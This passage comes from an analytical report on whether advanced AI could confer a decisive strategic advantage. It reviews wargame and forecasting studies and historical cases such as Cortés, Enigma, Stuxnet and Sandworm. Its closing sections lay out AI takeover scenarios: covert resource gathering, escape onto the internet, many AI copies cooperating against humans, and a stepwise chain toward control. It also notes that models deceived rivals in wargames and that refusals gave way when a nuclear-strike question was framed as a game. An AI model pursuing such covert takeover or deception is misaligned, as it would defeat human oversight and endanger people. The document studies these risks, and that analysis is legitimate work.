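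Most of that nuclear use was tactical, meaning strikes on military targets in the disputed area. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but it usually went further than it had announced once the crisis became serious. GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost when the game had no deadline, but became much more aggressive when there was one. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns and Gemini predicted that it would do so again, but on the 19th turn GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign and won.

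The models could clearly deceive one another and reason about what a rival expected. But each model played only twelve games. If deadlines had no effect on GPT-5.2, a difference as large as the one in the table would still appear about one time in 16. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) found less difference between models and people. Both chose more severe actions in the second round of its geopolitical simulations than in the first, and the human participants fell in the middle of the models' range. A simulated crisis may therefore encourage anyone to escalate, which makes it harder to tell whether escalation comes from the AI or the game.

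### When the rules are wrong

A simulation tests how well someone plays under its own rules. That is enough in chess, where the rules define the game, but the rules of a simulated war are somebody's guess about how wars work. A player who gets very good at the simulation will exploit any mistake in that guess.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which two countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource called oranium, and only Alpha has nuclear weapons. If Alpha arms its weapons in one round and launches them in another, it destroys Beta and wins. The game leaves out retaliation by allies, fallout and public outrage. A system trained by self-play would quickly learn to arm and launch as Alpha, which wins the game but would be catastrophic advice for a government. The game's simplicity is fine for its purpose, which is to compare how models behave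 in different languages, but a strategist could not safely learn from it.

Payne's much richer simulation has the same problem in a milder form. To imitate miscommunication and technical failure, it sometimes replaces a model's choice with a more aggressive one. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because this rule replaced a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2, including in its 19th-turn victory over Gemini. Counting only the outcomes would make GPT-5.2 seem the model most willing to start an all-out war, although only Gemini ever chose to.

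The results also differ from the historical record. In the simulation, opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear threats and actions, and no model chose any of the eight concession options. Real governments have made concessions in nuclear crises, as both sides did over Cuba in 1962, and none has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A strategist trained in this simulation might learn that nuclear threats rarely work and that opponents never compromise. Real crises are too rare to correct these lessons precisely, but Payne agrees that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against how people are known to reason.

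Models may also behave differently when a decision is presented to them as part of a game. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, several of the nine models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part once the researchers described the decision as a move in an academic game.

### AI against the best human forecasters

Forecasting contests avoid the problem of invented rules, because real events decide who was right. They matter for strategy because a good plan depends on accurate predictions of what other people will do. The usual human standard is the superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in earlier contests.

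The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a forecasting contest in which higher scores are better. On 20 April 2026, superforecasters scored 70.9 and the best AI system 67.9, according to a leaderboard reproduced in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). An earlier post from the institute, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had predicted that AI would catch up in November 2026. By July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

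Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, in which people worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally work in teams, which do better. The AI systems may also have been copying prediction markets. ForecastBench shows them the current market prices, and in an earlier round GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

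Most of these objections do not apply to a series of contests on the forecasting site Metaculus. AI systems, or bots, compete live against ten professional forecasters, who can discuss each question and whose forecasts the bots cannot see. In the spring contest, the professionals had three days for each question (Wilson, 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). The scores below compare a team of the ten best bots with the professionals, and zero is a tie. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. The last column uses this formula to show what each average score means.

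| Contest | Bots' average score | Bots' chance for an outcome the professionals gave 50% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 45% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 46% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 42% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports a result as close to a tie between professionals and bots as anyone could expect to measure. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, but in the spring professionals had taken nine of the top ten places.

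The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest in which people and bots compete individually. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a bot came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, partway through the summer contest, a bot was leading and AI held five of the top ten places. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concluded that AI now equals or beats the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions.

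### Has forecasting hit a ceiling?

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting has held so far. But a tie would be expected whether AI is in the middle of overtaking people or has reached a permanent ceiling. The bots gained almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, then one point by the summer, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, expects it to be clear by mid-2028 whether AI is overtaking people or has reached a ceiling.

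The ForecastBench data provide some evidence for a ceiling. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, checked whether any of 527 forecasters had beaten the market prices they were shown. None had convincingly, and the leading AI system and the superforecasters came closest. However, with so many forecasters, some would beat the market by luck, so Dominus had to set a high standard of proof. A forecaster with a small but real advantage could easily fail to meet it.

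A small advantage can also be worth a lot of money. The founder of a forecasting company told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This is only one founder's account, and people whose AIs lost money have less reason to talk about it. The founder did not expect to do it again, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money and similar AIs were starting to compete with it. The company could win only as much as less skilled people were willing to bet.

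These contests provide less evidence about the chaos objection. The questions in the spring contest were all resolved within about five months, so the results do not show how well AI can forecast several years ahead. The questions also mostly concern familiar kinds of event. Forecasters do much worse on AI progress itself. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of the year. These problems are seven famous mathematical questions, including the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone planning to win a decisive advantage with advanced AI would need to forecast this kind of unfamiliar event.

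### Long plans and short tasks

Barak and Edelman, two computer scientists writing in 2022, argue that even a very intelligent AI would have little advantage over people in long-term strategy. They accept that AI could far outperform humans at tasks whose results can be judged on their own, such as designing a bridge, writing a program or hacking. But they argue that nobody can confidently judge a ten-year plan for a company until someone has carried it out. Chance also matters more the further ahead a planner looks, and eventually a brilliant forecast is no better than a rule of thumb.

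They also argue that reinforcement learning is harder for longer plans, because it works only if the AI sometimes succeeds. If each step has a 5% chance of ruining the plan, 60% of ten-step plans succeed, but only 0.6% of hundred-step plans do. An AI would have fewer successes to learn from as its plans got longer. Chess programs can make up for this by playing millions of games, but a company cannot run its business millions of times.

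To make the comparison fair, Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect the AI-run firm to have little or no advantage, since the human-led firm can use AI for everything AI is best at.

They suggest in a footnote that this might not last. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of humans and chess programs beat programs playing alone, but since AlphaZero the humans have presumably had nothing to add. One reader objected that an AI would need to find only one long plan that humans could not match. Another doubted the division between short and long tasks, since mathematicians can follow a research programme for decades while chief executives worry about the next quarter.

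The argument also offers little reassurance about a human who commands an advanced AI. If the first firm's AI engineers were much better than everyone else's, its chief executive could make ordinary strategic decisions and still win. A government with an ordinary strategy could likewise win if its hackers were far better than its rivals'.

Researchers have begun to test AI's long-term planning by having it run simulated companies. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 12 models $200,000 and a start-up to manage for a simulated year, in each of three runs. Only three models consistently ended with more than they began with. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, finished with $1.27 million on average. One common mistake was taking on too many projects at once. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), which lasts 500 simulated days, most of the leading models struggled to avoid bankruptcy.

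Models did better in *FM-Bench* (2026), where they managed an organisation against rivals. Every model survived to the end, while simple programs with fixed rules failed in seven of their nine runs. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), eight models took turns running a coffee roaster in a supply chain of six firms, and the same AI always ran the other five. The most successful models sold at higher prices, and the best one also bought its supplies far more cheaply. Since the trading partners never changed, this suggests a better model can get better deals from a weaker one.

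The failures in the first two simulations are what Barak and Edelman would expect, but companies have released much stronger models since. The results also compare AI only with other AI or with simple programs. To test the argument properly, researchers would need to put experienced human managers with AI assistants into the same simulation as an AI working alone. Even then, a simulated market may be a poor copy of a real one. According to *Business Arena* (2026), a simulation is easier to score if it removes the hidden information, changing conditions and lack of a single correct course of action found in real markets, but it then leaves out much of what makes business hard.

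### Predicting what would happen if

A strategist needs answers to questions like "If we cut off their chip supply, will they attack?" Forecasters call these conditional questions. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute think AI has improved but is still behind the best humans.

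Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what an action would cause. Suppose countries usually cut off a rival's supplies only when they already expect a war. Wars would then often follow cut-offs, even if the cut-offs did nothing to cause them. To find the effect of a cut-off, a strategist would have to compare what happens with and without it from the same starting point, but can observe only one of the two.

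The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change a single decision and play on many times to see how often the outcome changes. They can then check whether an AI predicted the effect correctly. This would show whether an AI can reason about causes, though in a world much simpler than the real one.

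Some kinds of strategy can be tested easily in the real world. An AI can make thousands of forecasts about real events and learn within weeks which were right, and a trader or a hacker can try a small move on one target before using it on others. But a strategist can practise a large, unrepeatable move only in simulations. No government has received an ultimatum from a company whose AI could shut down its power grid, so neither forecasting records nor past wars show how a government would respond.

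## Cases from history: conquest, codebreaking and cyber attacks

Small armies have conquered empires, codebreakers have read an enemy's orders in wartime, and hackers have caused blackouts. These cases give some idea of what better thinking has achieved in conflicts, but each also required equipment, allies, stolen information or luck. Only the conquerors gained lasting control of the places they attacked, and even they left their most powerful rivals untouched.

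### A few hundred soldiers against an empire

In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, over 200,000 of them in the capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés captured the city a little over two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro marched into the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers and took the emperor hostage at their first meeting. By then Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, had seized several of the main ports of the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

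In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues from these conquests that a small force can sometimes conquer a much larger one with only somewhat better technology and cunning. He adds that an AI takeover "might even be possible without any new physical technologies", given better software for hacking, propaganda and military intelligence. Cortés never out-produced the Aztecs, which counts against Christiano's earlier objection that a small group would need an enormous rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. He recruited peoples who resented Aztec rule, and for the final assault he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies.

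To separate the effect of thinking from that of equipment, Kokotajlo imagines Cortés giving his weapons to 500 local warriors, training them and leaving. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, and concludes that the Spaniards were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience of conquest. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall similarly argues that Cortés followed methods that Spaniards had developed in the Caribbean, such as seizing a ruler and recruiting local allies, and was not an exceptional genius. If so, the Spaniards' cunning came from decades of trials on real people. An AI could read about all of those trials, but its opponents could too.

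The evidence of the conquerors' cunning also comes largely from the conquerors themselves. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that Spanish writers tried to make the conquest look like a just war and portrayed native people as childlike. These writers may therefore have exaggerated how easily the Spanish outwitted their opponents.

Restall's own explanation combines steel weapons with disease and divisions among native peoples. *predictions questions about conquistadors*, a list of forecasts made before reading the histories, ranks steel armour first, then horses, steel weapons and guns, though with only 20% confidence in the order. None of this equipment was new to Europeans in 1519, so the Spaniards won without new inventions. But the Aztecs could not have built a steel industry in two years, whereas a rival who is behind in software can often catch up in months.

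Historians and bloggers disagree most about disease. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay argued that smallpox and other European diseases decided both American conquests because local people had no immunity. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his successor, and two of the emperor's surviving sons then fought a civil war that was just ending when Pizarro arrived. The commenter added that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people did have immunity, until the late nineteenth century.

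Kokotajlo at first conceded that his lesson might hold only in "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew the concession after reading three long histories, and he writes in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion has not changed. The order of events in Mexico partly supports each side. Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage before smallpox arrived, but the Aztecs then drove him out, and he captured their capital only after the epidemic.

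Afonso is better evidence for Kokotajlo's view, because he had no help from plague or civil war and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. However, he wanted only ports, and he failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea. Together, the three cases are good evidence that a small force can seize a few key places, but weaker evidence that it can take over a whole society that is not already in crisis.

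Spain's advantage was decisive against the Aztecs and eventually against the Incas, although the conquest of Peru took until 1572. It was not decisive in Bostrom's sense, because France and the Ottoman Empire remained as dangerous to Spain as before. The victims were also isolated from one another, unlike modern governments, which would hear of such an attack the same day. Atahualpa, the emperor Pizarro captured, had apparently heard nothing about the fall of Tenochtitlán eleven years earlier.

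### Enigma: mathematics, machines and captured books

Codebreaking is a closer parallel to what AI might do, because much of it is mathematics. Germany's armed forces protected their radio messages with Enigma, an electrical cipher machine. When an operator pressed a key, current passed through a plugboard and three rotating wheels, called rotors, and lit up the letter to send. At least one rotor moved with every key press, so pressing the same key again usually gave a different letter. By the start of the Second World War, the German army's version had about 1.6 × 10²⁰ possible settings.

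The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out the wiring of the rotors at the end of 1932. Operators then encrypted a three-letter setting twice at the start of each message, so the first and fourth letters sent both stood for the same original letter. Rejewski turned such repetitions into equations, but they had too many unknowns to solve until French intelligence passed on settings it had bought from an official in the German cipher office. He also had to guess how the keyboard connected to the rotors. He tried alphabetical order and was right. The British codebreaker Dilly Knox was still stuck on the same question in 1939.

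Mathematics and stolen papers were enough to reconstruct the Enigma machine, but reading its messages every day took equipment. In December 1938 Germany began choosing the machine's three rotors from a set of five, which raised the number of possible rotor orders from 6 to 60. Rejewski later wrote that this was a change of quantity and not of quality. But the Poles had only six of the devices they used to find the daily settings, and they could not afford the sixty they now needed. In July 1939 they gave their methods to Britain and France.

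At Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman designed a more powerful machine, the bombe. Its operators began by guessing some of a message's words, such as the opening of a weather report. The bombe worked out what the guess implied about the plugboard and rejected any rotor position that led to a contradiction. It therefore had to test only about a million rotor settings (60 × 17,576). A bombe took about 20 minutes to test three rotor orders, so testing all 60 took nearly seven hours on one machine or 20 minutes on twenty. Britain had about 200 bombes by the end of the war, and nearly 10,000 people worked for Bletchley Park.

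The German navy used Enigma more carefully, and the British could not read its messages regularly without captured material. British sailors took codebooks and settings from trawlers, weather ships and, in May 1941, the submarine U-110. When German submarines in the Atlantic changed to a four-rotor machine in February 1942, Bletchley Park could read almost none of their messages for ten months. It began reading them again with the help of codebooks from another submarine, U-559, which sank with two of the British sailors who were searching it.

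Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and later wrote the official history of British wartime intelligence, estimated that codebreaking shortened the war by two to four years. This is an informed guess, and it depends on what else the Allies would have done without codebreaking. For example, the United States had atomic bombs by August 1945. The military historian John Keegan was more sceptical in *Intelligence in War* (2003). One of his examples is Crete, where the British commander learned of the German invasion plan from decoded messages in May 1941 but still lost the island. German codebreakers also read many of the Allies' convoy messages until mid-1943.

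Even on Hinsley's estimate, codebreaking helped an alliance with more factories, ships and soldiers win sooner, but it could not have beaten Germany by itself. It does show that such a secret can be kept for years. Britain did this partly by using the intelligence less than it could have, for instance by sending a plane to "discover" a ship that codebreakers had already located.

Bletchley Park had to design and build its machines, but a modern codebreaker can run a new method on ordinary computers as soon as somebody thinks of it, unless the method needs a quantum computer. Getting intercepted messages or stolen keys by thought alone is still as hard as it was in 1941.

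### Stuxnet and the cost of a careful attack

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It secretly changed the motor speed of the plant's centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its lighter and heavier atoms. *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) describes it as the first computer attack known to have caused physical damage across international boundaries. Press reports have attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially admitted responsibility.

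Stuxnet's makers could not have got far by thinking alone. Lewis (2020) recounts a 2007 test at the Idaho National Laboratory, in which a simulated cyber attack on a large electrical generator showed that such an attack could destroy hardware. The New York Times reported in January 2011 that Israel had tested Stuxnet on real centrifuges like those at Natanz. The makers also needed to know how the plant worked. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* had to combine the code with intelligence on the plant's design even to explain the attack afterwards. Natanz had no internet connection, so somebody had to carry the software in, knowingly or not. The operation took five years to develop, according to *The Subversive Trilemma*, a 2021 article by Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich.

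Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet take out 1000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant* concludes that the Stuxnet software failed if it was meant to destroy them all. If it was meant to break a limited number unnoticed, it may have succeeded for a while. But it spread far beyond Natanz, and an antivirus firm in Belarus found it in June 2010.

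Stuxnet's effect on Iran's nuclear programme is disputed. World Politics Review's *Stuxnet and Cyberpower in War* follows the New York Times in saying that Stuxnet significantly delayed the programme. But Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, used international inspectors' figures to argue in 2013 that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had grown during the attacks. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges by the time it agreed to limit its programme in 2015, so some of the world's most capable intelligence agencies had at best delayed it.

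### Blackouts, NotPetya and Viasat

Russia has used hacking against Ukraine since 2014. Conditions were unusually good because Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions and many Ukrainian industrial sites used Russian technology. Maschmeyer studied the five major disruptive attacks up to 2017. He attributes four to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, and the fifth, on the election commission, to hackers who probably worked for the same agency.

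| Target or name | Preparation | Immediate effect | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Disabled computers before a presidential election | Staff restored them from backups within 20 hours |
| Power companies, 2015 | 19 months | Blackout for 230,000 people | Staff restored power within 6 hours |
| Kyiv power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Blackout in part of the city | Staff restored power in 75 minutes |
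| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Destroyed data on about 500,000 computers in Ukraine | It spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Locked the data of about 200 victims | Little lasting effect |

Hackers spent 19 months preparing the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, which affected less than 1% of the population and interrupted about 0.015% of the country's daily electricity use. Engineers ended it by switching to manual control, which the hackers could not stop. In 2016 they aimed to do more damage, but they made a basic mistake in how their software addressed the equipment, and the engineers already knew how to respond.

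NotPetya was much more destructive. Sandworm broke into the Ukrainian company that made a popular accounting program and hid the malware in an update, so customers installed it automatically. The attack cut Ukraine's economic output for 2017 by about 0.5%, or roughly half a billion dollars. It spread further than its makers seem to have expected, hitting the Russian state oil company Rosneft among others. The United States imposed sanctions on Russian intelligence officers, and Ukraine kept its policy of moving closer to the European Union.

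Maschmeyer found no evidence that Russia coordinated any of these attacks with its military or diplomatic moves. Russia took Crimea with soldiers and local allies, and hacking played no part.

Russia combined hacking with force at the start of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before troops crossed the border, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. Some Ukrainian military units used the network. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, at first called it a huge loss of communications, but later explained that the army had mainly relied on other links. The attack was the best timed of the six, but it gave Russia at most a brief advantage, which was not enough to take Kyiv.

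### Why hacking has seldom decided a conflict

The political scientist Erik Gartzke argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that most damage from a cyber attack is temporary, so it helps the attacker only if soldiers or others can exploit it before the victim recovers. That makes hacking most useful to states that are already strong. Hacking is also a poor way to make threats, because proving that you can enter a network shows its owner what to fix, whereas parading tanks doesn't make them less effective.

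In a 2013 study of Stuxnet, Lindsay similarly concluded that cyber weapons slightly increased the power of the strong over the weak and were harder to make than people had assumed. In a 2015 article, Gartzke and Lindsay added that hackers rely on deceiving their victims, who can set traps of their own, such as false files and decoy computers.

Other scholars, whom Maschmeyer calls cyber revolutionaries, expect the internet's speed, reach and anonymity to let states shift the balance of power without going to war. Maschmeyer replies that no attacker can have all of these benefits at once. He identifies three things that an attacker wants:

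- speed, or how soon the operation takes effect
- intensity, or how badly it affects each target and how many targets it affects
- control over the target system and over what happens to it

Hackers face what Maschmeyer calls the subversive trilemma, in which improving speed, intensity or control tends to make the other two worse. Hackers who hurry have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes. Those who attack more systems run a higher risk that one victim will notice and warn the rest. Greater care takes time, and often means choosing fewer or less important targets. The NotPetya malware was fast and intense but went out of control. Its successor, BadRabbit, used largely the same code with more safeguards, and took twice as long to achieve much less.

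Traditional spies face the same trade-offs, but Maschmeyer thinks hackers are even more constrained, according to Ewbank's (2025) review of his later book on the subject. Unlike spies, who can blackmail a guard or force a door, hackers cannot use force to get past program code. Maschmeyer also distinguishes three uses of subversion: manipulating a rival's policy, slowly eroding its strength, and overthrowing its government. In *A new and better quiet option*, Maschmeyer (2023) concludes that hacking can only achieve erosion.

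Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objects that this assessment ignores several key factors. The theory is hard to refute with these five cases, because a quick attack that goes wrong counts as support, and so does a slow one that goes wrong if it aimed for intense effects. The 2016 blackout took longer to prepare than the 2015 one and still gave the hackers less control.

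The historical pattern is clearer than the theory that explains it. Replying to Healey, Maschmeyer (2022) argues in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that hacking becomes less effective as goals become more important and urgent. Overcoming every rival before any of them catches up is about as important and urgent as a goal can be. However, Maschmeyer thinks hacking could matter more between nuclear powers such as the United States and China, because ordinary military force would be too dangerous to use.

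### Which of these limits could AI remove?

Maschmeyer's trade-offs assume that everything else stays the same, including the attackers' skill and numbers. Better hackers could work faster, do more damage and keep more control at once, though they would still have to give up some of one to gain more of another.

The easiest limit to remove would be the time people spend studying a target. Before the 2015 blackout, Sandworm needed about five months to get from the power companies' office computers to their control systems, and another fourteen to learn how to operate them. If AI had done this work 100 times as fast, the 19 months would have shrunk to about six days, but the power companies' engineers would still have restored the electricity in six hours.

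AI might also let attackers reach many targets without losing control. Sandworm let NotPetya spread by itself because no hacking group has enough people to supervise hundreds of thousands of break-ins. An AI could carry out thousands of separate break-ins and supervise each one, but they would be hard to keep secret. If each of 5,000 break-ins had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the whole operation, the chance of exposure would be over 99%. An AI could reduce this risk by using a different method for each target, though Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at avoiding detection.

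Some of Sandworm's failures were simple oversights, and a patient AI with the equipment's manuals might have caught the mistake in the 2016 attack. But attackers also need facts that are not in any manual. The hackers of 2014 did not realise that the election commission could restore its systems from backups, and to learn this somebody would have had to look inside the commission's network. Stuxnet's makers needed centrifuges to practise on, and an AI would probably need them too.

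More labour does not help an attacker against a switch that an engineer can turn by hand, a telephone line the attacker cannot reach or a backup in a locked cupboard. It also does not supply the army that Gartzke thinks an attacker needs. Ukraine was lucky that its Soviet-era power equipment was easy to run by hand. A country that had automated everything and dismissed its engineers would recover more slowly, so the protection seen in these cases could disappear even if hacking did not improve.

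### PHP2Shell

AI recently helped defenders find serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, before attackers did. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had noticed some bugs in PHP in 2024 but could find no way to exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026 the security firm Calif found that attackers could use two flaws, now known as PHP2Shell, to run their own commands on other people's servers.

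Calif found the first flaw in August with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, in an audit that OpenAI paid for. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that Wiz, Google's security company, independently found both flaws within weeks. Calif used only models that anyone could buy, and thought knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. The finders told PHP's maintainers, who privately gave the fixes to the largest web hosts before publishing them on 21 October.

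Word leaked a couple of days early. British and European cyber agencies advised organisations to take systems offline, and many did. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaws. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed. Four days later the US cybersecurity agency confirmed that some attackers had succeeded, but *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reported that the feared mass attacks had not happened.

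The defenders' lead was still smaller than it seems. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October, four days before the patches were released. Whittaker thinks that a few skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Many servers also run old versions of PHP and may stay vulnerable for a long time.

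The most serious known campaign was small and selective. The security firm Dream told Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, that hackers it believes to be Chinese picked 240 of about 19,000 firewalls and broke into 24. Most of the attacks came on 23 and 24 October, within three days of the repairs. On 22 of the firewalls, the hackers only left themselves a way back in. The other two seemed to belong to an organisation linked to the US government. Dream thinks the hackers probably still have access to its internal network, though one of the two firewalls crashed and never came back online.

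This fits Maschmeyer's theory fairly well, because the hackers moved fast, reached few targets and lost control of one of the best targets. Experts told Greig that most attacks using these flaws would have to be adapted to each target. That takes skill, and a shortage of people who could do it probably protected many of the remaining servers. AI could make a difference by doing some of this work.

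By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The lack of mass attacks cannot settle that, since the emergency repairs and shutdowns may have prevented them. The outcome also depended on who found the flaws first. An attacker who found them in August and told nobody would have had a way into a large part of the web, but Wiz's discovery a few weeks later suggests that others might soon have found the flaws too.

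### The failures that people forget

People remember Cortés because he won. Kokotajlo denies that he chose only convenient examples, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and he guessed that a third case existed before he had heard of Afonso. But Spaniards with the same weapons and experience often failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Hernando de Soto, one of Pizarro's former captains, died beside the Mississippi in 1542 without finding another empire like that of the Incas. The Mapuche of southern Chile kept their independence into the nineteenth century. Counting these expeditions would give a much lower estimate of a small force's chance of conquest.

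The record of hacking may be biased in the opposite direction, because everyone notices a blackout, but a government that has read its rival's plans for ten years will not announce it. Maschmeyer deliberately studied attacks meant to cause disruption and left out spying. Five cases are also very few. None changed Ukraine's course, but even if each attack had a 45% chance of succeeding, all five would fail about 5% of the time.

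Neither the attackers in these cases nor their opponents were superhuman, so the cases cannot show how far a much more capable attacker would get. A Ukrainian security expert told Maschmeyer that the Sandworm hackers were "just people" who had made mistakes before. A more capable attacker might have avoided all of Sandworm's mistakes, but the engineers in Ukraine could still have turned the power back on by hand.

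## Whether the gains could add up to a decisive advantage

Russian hackers cut power to part of Ukraine, but no army was ready to exploit the blackout. The holder of an advanced AI might do better, because a lead in one field can supply what another lacks. Hacking and trading bring in money, which buys chips and staff. Persuasion brings in people who can do physical work and give the holder access to existing factories, laboratories and weapons, so the holder does not have to invent new ones.

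Nobody has tried to win a decisive advantage with AI, so writers on the subject rely on scenarios, step-by-step stories of how events might go. A good scenario can expose a step that nobody knows how to take, but it cannot show how likely the whole story is. Extra detail tends to make a story more convincing but less likely to be exactly right.

### Hide, then strike

Bostrom's takeover scenario in *Superintelligence* has a covert phase, in which the AI conceals its goals and gathers resources, and an overt phase, in which it is strong enough to stop hiding. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, describes a similar "classic" takeover, in which the AI escapes onto the internet, secretly builds influence and then attacks.

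In Bostrom's best-known scenario, the AI attacks with weapons made with nanotechnology, which it would not have if physical science kept its present pace. But Bostrom adds that an AI could instead take over political processes, manipulate financial markets or hack existing weapons, though this might be slow.

Slowness matters because secrets leak over time. pimpale separates public capabilities, which still work once everyone knows about them, from covert ones, which do not. Covert capabilities make poor threats, as Gartzke argued about hacking. Most of what an AI could win through hacking, codebreaking and persuasion is covert. To dictate terms openly, whoever held these secrets would have to turn them into something that still works after exposure, such as an army's loyalty or control of the chip supply.

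### Hundreds of millions of copies

Bostrom's AI has superhuman abilities, but Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that ordinary human ability might be enough, because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky assumed that somebody trains the first human-level AI in about 2036. The computers used to train it could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year each. That number is equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population and is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces. The copies could also earn money and rent more computers to run further copies.

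Hundreds of millions of copies of one mind would help with work that many can do at once, such as supervising thousands of break-ins, but less with work where each step has to wait for the one before. They would also be less varied than the same number of people, so they could share weaknesses. For example, the Go program KataGo had a weakness that an amateur could learn to exploit, and every copy had it.

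If many companies and governments have AI, a balance of power might stop any of them from dominating. Karnofsky replies that this would not protect people if the AIs on every side cooperated against humans. In that case, only the AIs' total resources compared with humans' would matter. This argument depends on the AIs cooperating, which the essay assumes and does not try to prove. The reply does not apply to a company or government that wants to dominate others, because its rivals' AIs would presumably be working for the rivals.

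### One chain, link by link

Suppose a small group controls an AI that is several months ahead of all others at hacking, trading and persuasion. The group might try to gain a decisive advantage in four linked steps.

| Link | Best evidence that it could work | What takes physical time |
|---|---|---|
| Money: turning skill into cash and chips | Thefts and trading profits that have already happened | Making new chips |
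| People: turning money into helpers | Ordinary hiring; experiments with donations and petitions | Finding helpers and learning whom to trust |
| Access: using helpers and hacking to reach factories, laboratories and weapons | Break-ins on practice networks and ordinary products | Travel, supplies, repairs and production |
| Control: stopping every rival for good | None | Whatever rivals can make it wait for |

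There is good evidence that hacking can raise money. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, point out that North Korea has stolen billions of dollars through hacking, and it began doing so long before AI was any help. (Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang founded the AI company Scale AI.) A group with money can rent chips the same day if somebody has spare ones. Theft on North Korea's scale could finance a conspiracy, but it would not let the group outbuild the largest technology companies, which spend far more than a few billion dollars on data centres.

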